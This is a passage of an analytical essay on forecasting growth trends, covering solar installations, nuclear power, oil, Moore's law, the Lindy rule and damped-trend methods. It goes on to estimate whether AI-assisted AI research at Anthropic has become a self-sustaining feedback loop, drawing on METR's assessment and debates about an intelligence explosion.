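Recent forecasts have also been too high. In early 2025 BloombergNEF expected the world to install 753 GW of solar in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By October 2026 it had cut that forecast to 584 GW, and at the end of November it cut it to 556 GW. The IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025, which Øvrebø calls the first fall in more than a decade. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who criticised the IEA for its caution, expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030. The IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*.

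PV Tech gives total solar capacity at the end of 2025 as about 2,800 GW. If that is the inflection point of a logistic curve, which is halfway to the ceiling, capacity will level off at about 5,600 GW. Hardly anyone expects growth to stop there. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that the IEA expects almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, over three-quarters of it solar. Solar capacity would then exceed 6,400 GW by the end of 2031.

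The analytics firm GlobalData blames the fall in annual installations on policy changes in a few large markets and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). That may be right, but the policies that changed had helped drive the growth. Even with the fall, total capacity should grow by nearly 20 per cent in 2026.

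### Growth in individual countries

World totals can hide slowdowns in individual countries. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted S-curves to the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95 per cent of the world's electricity. They measured growth as the extra electricity generated each year, as a share of the country's total supply. According to the researchers' Breakthrough Institute summary, *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, wind and solar had taken off in more than half of the countries, supplying at least 1 per cent of electricity. Most countries with steady growth had already passed the inflection point.

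| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Average maximum growth per year | 0.8% of supply | 0.6% of supply |
| Middle half of countries | 0.6–1.1% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Rarely exceeded in large countries | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Fastest country | 2.6% (Ireland) | 1.8% (Chile) |
| Exceeded worldwide in half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Cherp and colleagues found no faster growth in countries that started later, even though these countries could buy cheaper equipment and learn from others. Solar power even seemed to grow more slowly there. They explain that whatever delays a technology in a country, such as weak institutions or little money, also slows its growth later. They concluded that climate scenarios overestimate how fast wind and solar can expand.

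Later growth has contradicted that conclusion for solar power. Worldwide solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, equal to at least 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity supply. It more than doubled in the three years to 2025, with an average annual increase equal to at least 1.3 per cent of supply. Relative to electricity supply, solar power therefore grew faster worldwide than it had in almost any large country in the study.

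Some of the national plateaus were also temporary. Germany installed 7 to 8 GW of solar a year from 2010 to 2012, then less than 2 GW a year in the middle of the decade after cutting its subsidies. In 2025 it installed 17 GW. An S-curve fitted in 2016 would have shown a convincing inflection point but put the ceiling too low, as forecasts of new products also tend to do.

### Nuclear power and oil

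Nuclear power stalled for much longer. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors to be running in the United States by 2000, but only 104 were. World capacity grew nearly twentyfold from 1970 to 1990, then by only about a fifth over the next three decades.

Nuclear power stopped growing because building more plants did not lower their cost. Demand for electricity was still rising. In the United States especially, newer plants cost more than older ones, as regulators added safety requirements and construction took longer. If each doubling of output raises the cost, higher sales lead to lower sales later, and the loop becomes a balancing one. Construction costs were already evidence of this in the 1970s, but the number of running reactors kept rising well after that as utilities opened plants they had already ordered.

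The best-known successful forecast of a peak is Hubbert's 1956 forecast of United States oil production. He started with estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, rather than inferring that limit from the curve, and drew bell-shaped curves of yearly output with areas equal to those totals. A total of 150 billion barrels put the peak around 1965, and 200 billion put it around 1970.

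Output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to about 5 million by 2008. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure water, and began extracting oil from shale. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's curve had matched the rise and fall of production for half a century, but his ceiling applied only to oil that companies could extract with the methods of the time.

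### The end of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Engineers have repeatedly predicted the end of this trend.

Many of these predictions identified real obstacles. For example, chipmakers print circuits with light, and for years engineers expected this to fail once the features were smaller than the light's wavelength. Chipmakers got round the problem with better lenses, repeated exposures and eventually light of a much shorter wavelength. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly one every two years.

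Part of the increase came from making chips larger. The H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 1971 chip, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues also estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This growing workforce was an outside driver that the straight line on the chart does not show.

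Other measures of progress did slow. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3,800 in 2004, but the fastest now reach only about 6,000. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson put the yearly improvement in a single processor's performance at 52 per cent from 1986 to 2003 and about 3.5 per cent after 2015. A prediction in 2003 that computers would stop improving at the old rate was therefore right about clock speed but wrong about transistor counts. Chip designers used the extra transistors to run many calculations at once, which helped with graphics and AI but much less with tasks that have to run step by step.

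### Technologies missing from the record

Solar panels, reactors and chips are famous, and all became large industries before anyone compared their records. In the 1970s several companies developed magnetic bubble memory, expecting it to replace disk drives. Most had given up by the mid-1980s, and few collections of long-term technology trends include it. Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies are also skewed toward technologies that lasted, since researchers can only collect long cost records for products that somebody kept making.

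Suppose 100 technologies start to grow, 60 stall within five years, another 25 stall before year 20, and 15 are still growing at year 20. A collection limited to technologies that grew for at least 20 years includes only those 15, so early stalls seem never to happen. But a technology still growing at year five had only a 15 in 40, or 38 per cent, chance of reaching year 20. To estimate that chance for real technologies, researchers need a list of every technology that was growing at year five, compiled without knowing what happened next.

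This selection does not justify the IEA's low solar projections, because solar power had already grown for decades when the IEA made most of them. The selection matters more for a five-year-old technology.

### Guessing from age alone

According to the Lindy rule, if we know only how long a trend has lasted, we should expect it to last about as long again.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the idea a mathematical form in *Nature* in 1993. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) traces it to his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50 per cent chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. The time remaining is three times the Wall's age at the start of that middle half and a third of its age at the end. He therefore gave even odds that the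 Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If something has lasted a years, then

probability that it lasts at least t more years = a/(a + t).

Scott Alexander applies this rule to progress in AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Most people date the current era of scaling up AI models from 2019, which makes it seven years old. By this rule, the probability that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78 per cent.

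Under this rule the median remaining life is seven years, with a 10 per cent chance of at least 63 more years and a 1 per cent chance of at least 693. The probability of lasting longer falls so slowly that the mean remaining life is infinite. Alexander writes that a process continues "on average" about as long as it already has, which is true only if "average" means the median.

The answer also depends on the starting date. Alexander mentions that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, which would make the trend nine years old and lower its chance of ending within two years from 22 per cent to 18. Counting from 2024, when the faster growth that METR measured began, makes the trend two years old and raises that chance to 50 per cent. The rule only gives the chance that the trend will change, and the change could equally be an acceleration.

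### Why the rule can fail

Caves, a physicist, objects that Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. In a large collection of things that are still going, half are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that something eight years old has an even chance of reaching 16. Once we know its age, we should look at how long similar things lasted, leave out those that ended before that age, and base the estimate on the rest.

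One of his examples is a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 50 per cent chance of living beyond 100 and a 33 per cent chance of living beyond 150. Another example is an excited atom that has lasted 15 minutes, of a kind that decays after 20 minutes on average. The rule gives it a 20 per cent chance of lasting another hour. The true figure is 5 per cent, however long the atom has already lasted, because such atoms don't wear out.

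In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. He offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Caves would win a bet if the dog died before reaching twice its age. By Gott's rule, accepting all six bets would have earned Gott $3,000 on average. Gott declined, and said that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

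The later paper also corrects the usual derivation from probability theory, which starts with an assumption about how likely each total lifetime T is before the age is known. Gott assumed a probability proportional to 1/T, which treats all time scales alike. But his calculation leaves out the fact that things that last longer are more likely to still be going when an observer comes along. When this is included, the assumption that leads to his rule is a probability proportional to 1/T². Caves accepts that this assumption is reasonable if we can't identify any time scale, and he calls the rule "your best bet" in that case. He thinks such cases are rare, especially among human institutions and inventions.

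Solar power shows how much a known time scale matters. Its growth trend began in 1983, more than 40 years ago, so the rule gives even odds that it will last another 40. If solar plants kept growing at the 2025 rate of 27 per cent a year, their output would match the world's current electricity use in little more than ten years and reach well over a thousand times that amount in 40. The number of doublings left before a ceiling is a time scale too, and it gets shorter as the trend gets older.

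Under the rule, by contrast, a trend becomes less likely to end in the next year the longer it has lasted. The chance is 1 in 8 for a seven-year-old trend and 1 in 41 for one that has lasted 40 years. This makes sense if survival is evidence that a process is robust, as it may be for a book or a custom. But a process that is using up its market becomes more likely to end soon as it ages.

### Forecasts that let the trend fade

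A forecaster can avoid choosing a date by assuming that the trend gradually weakens. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added this to Holt's method, a standard way of forecasting sales. Holt's method estimates the current level, S, and the current rise per period, T, giving more weight to recent data. It then adds T for every period ahead. The damped version multiplies the rise by a number φ each time, so the forecast m periods ahead is

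S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m)T.

Suppose a shop sells 100 bicycles a year and sales are rising by 10 a year. Without damping, the forecast is 200 in ten years. With φ at 0.8, sales rise by 8 in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Sales reach 136 after ten years and never exceed 140. The arithmetic is the same as for a loop with a gain of 0.8.

The researchers tested both versions on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition, including company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. They held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one, fitted the methods to the rest, and compared the forecasts with the held-back values.

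| Periods ahead | Average error without damping | Average error with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |

Damping helped most at long range, where the undamped forecasts tended to overshoot. It reduced the median error only from 8.8 to 8.4 per cent, so much of the benefit came from avoiding very large errors.

The method sets φ separately for each series, using the value that would have given the best forecasts in the past, so it can leave a strong trend almost undamped. In a smaller sample, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of them, and its accuracy was about the same as without damping. When the trend was strong, forecasts from a rival method that damped every series were well below the actual figures.

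*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) later fitted the method to 3,003 series from a larger competition. The fitted model included some damping in 84 per cent of them, or 70 per cent when the starting values were set differently. For the yearly series, the shares were 71 and 57 per cent.

They also interpreted φ as the probability that a trend survives from one period to the next. With φ at 0.9, a trend has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, however old it is. Under the Lindy rule, that chance falls as the trend ages. For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of surviving another seven years is similar, at 48 per cent with φ at 0.9 and 50 per cent under the Lindy rule. The chances of surviving another 20 years are 12 and 26 per cent respectively.

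### Damping applied to solar power

Most series in these competitions were ordinary business and economic statistics, and no forecast went more than six years ahead. Few of the series grew nearly as fast as solar power. Damping can also work for exponential growth if the forecaster applies it to the growth rate.

In 2018 the world installed about 100 GW of solar panels. Suppose a forecaster that year used the 42.5 per cent growth rate that Farmer and Lafond had measured up to 2013, and damped its logarithm.

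| Method | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 100 GW | 100 GW |
| φ = 0.9 | 530 GW | 610 GW |
| φ = 0.95 | 760 GW | 960 GW |
| No damping | 1,190 GW | 1,700 GW |
| Counts for 2025, latest forecasts for 2026 | 605–664 GW | 547–556 GW |

Both damped forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the actual value than either extreme. But this is only one case, and nobody in 2018 could have known which φ to use. Even the choice between 0.9 and 0.95 changes the forecast for 2026 by more than half.

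## Does AI research now sustain its own acceleration?

AI research probably doesn't sustain its own acceleration yet, although the estimates are too rough to rule it out. AI already speeds up AI research, and at Anthropic the pace of progress on measurable tasks seems to have roughly doubled. But a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can also double the pace, so the doubling doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

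### The three links of the loop

AI researchers look for better algorithms, which get the same ability from less computing power. Better algorithms also make models more capable, which helps researchers find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches it by a factor of 700.

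In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition of the acceleration test, that E must be above 1, into a product of three links:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

We can call this product the strength of the loop. It isn't equal to E, but it passes 1 exactly when E does.

For the last link, they measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with ten times as much computing power score about 15 points higher, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. They assumed that a tenfold improvement in algorithms has the same effect, so they set this link to 6.5.

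The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have grown at roughly the same rate, with the staff of leading laboratories growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or about 1.

There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining link, the effect of capability on research effort. For the product to exceed 1, this link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation the loop would be self-sustaining if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

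Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent a point. The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, well below the threshold.

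### How easily the result changes

In a note for METR, two of the researchers called this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with the Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, which is one reason for caution.

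The speed of algorithmic progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which cover the whole process of building a model, not only the first stage of training. The table shows how these estimates change the result if research inputs still triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point | Loop strength if staff are 4 times as productive | Loop strength if they are twice as productive |
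|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls below 9 per cent, so the same poll implies self-sustaining acceleration. The loop stays below the threshold in every row if productivity doubles.

The last row also assumes that research effort grew no faster than before. If it grew tenfold as well, the return to research would go back to 1 and the loop strength to 0.56. Some inputs have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models that write code had increased 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share was at the start, so its effect on total research effort is unclear.

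The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model in October 2026 estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those answers were accurate, and the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, the most recent gain would exceed 15 per cent a point. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

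### If AI did all the research

If AI systems replaced human researchers completely, and making the algorithms 1 per cent more efficient provided 1 per cent more research effort from the same chips, the last two links would multiply to 1. The strength of the loop would then equal the return to research.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) therefore focuses on whether this return is above or below 1. It concludes that feedback from automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the calibration above, the return is 1 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and 2.1 if it rises tenfold. So full automation would put the loop at the threshold on the lower estimate and at about twice the threshold on the higher one.

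This case is much more favourable than today's, in which people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's work among studies that found past software progress would not have accelerated without additional feedback.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power on experiments in 2024, and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If AI makes the staff faster but the number of chips stays the same, a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold the research back.

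How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and computing power. If the two are equally important initially, the formula from the discussion of limits gives these gains in research output.

| Gain in staff productivity | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 12-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.5-fold | 5.0-fold |

When σ is 1, a fourfold gain for the staff only doubles research output. The last column of the previous table covers this case, and the loop there is below the threshold even with tenfold algorithmic progress. The choice of σ makes little difference so far, but it will matter more if AI keeps making the staff faster. At a σ of 0.5, going from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain adds hardly any research output.

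In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power at leading laboratories. The two inputs came out as substitutes in one version of their model and as complements in another, which assumes that experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Later that year Anson Ho and Whitfill argued that only experiments could settle the debate.

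Computing power may also affect how much a laboratory gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would gain less from them than assumed in the calibration. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and they might look for different ones if they ran short of chips.

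Experiments with AI agents suggest that extra spending can also run into diminishing returns quickly. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent. Anthropic reports a much better result from its own test, in which Mythos Preview made a piece of training code about 52 times as fast. But that code had plenty of room for improvement, since a skilled person can make it four times as fast in four to eight hours.

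### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev arrives at the same threshold by following what happens to one small improvement. Suppose researchers find a trick that puts their model slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better model speeds up later research, which widens the lead. But the researchers have also used up the easy discoveries sooner, so their later work is harder, which narrows it. Burtsev's reproduction number compares the two effects:

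R = χa/σ.

Here a is the percentage by which research could speed up for each 1 per cent gain in capability, and χ is the share of this benefit that reaches the next model. σ is the percentage by which progress gets harder for each 1 per cent gain, and is unrelated to substitution. If a is 0.6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, R is 1.5.

The value of χ depends on the whole development process. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can check it. Code can't help build the next model while it waits for review, so the delay lowers χ. A company could raise χ by reviewing code faster, even if its AI got no better.

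To derive the formula, let ξ be the lead, v the speed of progress and τ the time an improvement takes to come back as faster research. Then

dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vχaξ(t − τ).

The first term is the growing difficulty, and the second is the help from the lead as it was τ years ago. If the lead is constant, the terms cancel when χa equals σ, which is when R is 1. The lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

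The speed of progress, v, multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect the threshold. A company that doubles its staff and chips will progress faster, but in this model that alone can't make its research self-sustaining. If the elasticities are constant, R equals the loop strength in the calibration, so 0.56 is also an estimate of R.

### Why crossing the threshold may not show

Near the threshold, the lead grows at a yearly rate of about

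vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ).

Suppose research gets 20 per cent harder each year at the current pace, and an improvement takes half a year to speed up further research. With R at 1.1, a lead grows by 1.8 per cent a year and takes 38 years to double. With R at 2, it doubles in about four years. A company whose R had just passed 1 would notice almost no change for years, much as Fermi's pile took hours to respond when it was close to critical.

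Faster research makes the lead grow faster, but only up to a rate of (ln R)/τ, where τ is the length of the development cycle. The same formula gives the growth rate of an epidemic, with τ as the generation time. If R is 2 and the cycle takes half a year, the lead can double at most once every six months, however many researchers and chips the company has.

Burtsev's simulations suggest that crossing the threshold of R = 1 may matter less than expected. In one, R peaks at about 1.06, then falls below 1 because research gets harder. The simulated AI still reaches a chosen milestone after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. In another, R stays well below 1, but feedback shortens the time to a more distant milestone from 96 years to 74. Nobody has measured the parameters behind these figures, so the results illustrate the mechanism but are not useful as forecasts.

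Laboratories also learn from one another, so the field can be above the threshold even when no single laboratory is. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, and each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.4 further improvements at the other. Their combined R is 1.1. A study of one laboratory could miss that the field is above the threshold.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the available figures come from AI companies themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026 to grade its research work from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages.

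| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8-fold (second quarter of 2026) | Anthropic |
| Research work at Anthropic that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on writing code with AI | 100-fold rise in six months (to July 2026) | OpenAI |
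| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's data |

These numbers show that the companies use AI far more than they did a year earlier, but the first four are weak evidence of how strong the loop is. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 26 per cent is also hard to convert into a gain in speed. If the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went on at the old speed, research would be only 35 per cent faster. The actual gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people still supervise. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

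OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target shows what the company hopes to do, but its research loop could pass the threshold for sustaining its own acceleration before or after that date.

### From "not yet" to "about twice"

Anthropic has committed to stronger security measures if AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

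Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it described a speed-up of more than 2 as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

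METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main finding, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI. Anthropic's own assessment had also changed. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the company said in a filing for its stock-market listing, a few days before METR published, that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

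The estimate of a doubling is not robust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

The figure of 80 per cent is harder still to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence that remained hidden often had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,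 accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

That is a reasonable motive, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement without seeing its evidence. The finding that progress sped up rests on benchmark scores and deserves more confidence than the explanation of why it did.

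### What a doubling implies about the loop

If staff and computing power keep growing at their old pace, a feedback loop with strength S below 1 eventually makes models improve 1/(1 − S) times as fast as they would without the loop. Reactor physics applies the same multiplier to neutrons rather than growth rates.

| Loop strength | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 0.50 | 2 times |
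| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

So METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, is consistent with a loop below the threshold. The September calibration, at 0.56, implies an eventual speed-up of 2.3, which is close to what METR found. This agreement is encouraging but weak, because the calibration used a self-reported productivity gain that is probably too high.

The same doubling also fits a loop that is above the threshold and has only recently become strong. The pace of progress would then keep rising, past double and then triple its earlier rate. We can't tell the two cases apart from one measurement of the speed-up, just as Fermi couldn't have told from a single neutron count whether the count would level off.

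The acceleration test requires outside inputs to stay fixed, but they were growing too. Hyperdimensional mentions some sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who objected that spending on computing power seemed to drive Anthropic's progress and was growing even faster. METR's finding only partly addresses this objection. If training computing power grew at a steady rate, it can explain steady progress but not a change of pace. However, companies also use computing power to run experiments and AI agents. If investors pay for a sudden increase in that computing power, part of the effect attributed to AI comes from their money.

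AI may have more than doubled the speed of research itself. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI assistance speeds up only the research, while progress also depends on chips and data. If training computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, the rates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, then algorithms contributed about 42 per cent of the growth in capability. To double the total growth rate while computing power grows as before, algorithmic progress must become 3.4 times as fast, which means a fortyfold gain in efficiency each year. That rate is so high that either AI has transformed Anthropic's research or the benchmark index overstates the change.

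Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that an acceleration has begun. He reads results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores have risen. METR published its findings after he wrote in September, but they don't refute him, because METR measured well-defined tasks that are easy to check.

Both could be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for other work. The loop depends only on the narrow ones, so it could accelerate while most others improve at the old pace. But if finding better algorithms also takes judgement about which problems to work on, slow progress on real research tasks would weaken the loop. Anthropic says that large gaps in this kind of judgement remain.

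### Measurements that would decide it

More benchmark scores would help show whether the loop has strengthened. If its strength stays at about 0.5, Anthropic's speed-up should settle near twofold. If the speed-up climbs past threefold while staff and computing power grow at the same rates as before, the loop must have become stronger than METR's range now implies. But its strength might still be below 1, since a strength of 0.8 eventually gives a fivefold speed-up.

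To measure the links, researchers need data that only the laboratories have. The most useful would be data on the computing power used for each model since 2024, which would show whether algorithmic efficiency now triples each year or rises tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for a breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments, data and running AI agents. There are no public figures for spending on running agents.

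To test for the bottleneck, they suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone achieves little but doubling both achieves a lot, the two are complements.

The effect of capability on research is the least certain link and would be the most valuable to test. A laboratory could randomly choose some of its teams to receive a model that scores five points higher on the ECI, leave the others with the old one, and keep everyone's computing power the same. It could then compare how much each group improved the algorithms, without relying on lines of code or the teams' own estimates.

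Whether algorithmic efficiency triples or rises tenfold each year, the loop would be below the threshold if the first group achieved less than 1.4 times as much, and above it if the group achieved more than 2.2 times as much. Between those values, whether the loop is above the threshold would depend on how fast the algorithms are improving. The laboratory would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because the effect seems to be growing.

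## Which arguments that a loop will fizzle hold, and which fail?

An argument that a loop will fizzle holds if it includes a number that implies an early end, such as a measured gain below 1 or a ceiling only a few doublings away. Most published arguments show only that some limit or friction exists, which hardly anyone disputes, and then assume that the limit is close or the friction is large. Many examples come from the debate about whether AI that improves AI would cause an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-sustaining rise in ability.

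### All growth ends

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* starts with the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish, and admits that the important question is when growth will slow. It argues that limits on computing power, algorithms, training data, experiments and the predictability of the world will stop AI near the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten.

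The argument about data is the most specific. The essay assumes that developers have used 10 per cent of all books and internet text, and that steady improvement requires exponentially more text. The remaining 90 per cent would then allow only one more tenfold increase. This is the right kind of calculation, but the 10 per cent is a guess, and the limit applies only to AI that learns from what people have written. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. The essay's answer is that Go is easy to simulate and the real world is not. That is a fair point about robots, but the difficulty matters much less in programming or mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

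Weather forecasters have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade since the 1980s. This contradicts the essay's claim that nobody can forecast the weather more than three days ahead, which it uses to argue that the world is unpredictable. Chaos in the atmosphere does set a limit, probably at about two weeks, but forecasts improved for decades without reaching it.

One reader of the essay agreed that AI progress will follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. Human brains are limited by neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second and by the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal, and computers have neither limit. Researchers who take an explosion seriously also accept that growth ends. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes accelerating growth as always one part of an S-curve. The two sides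 therefore disagree about how far AI will advance before progress levels off.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI software could become between 1 million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over the research, which is 20 to 53 doublings. The range is too wide for a useful forecast, but even the low end leaves room for a lot of growth.

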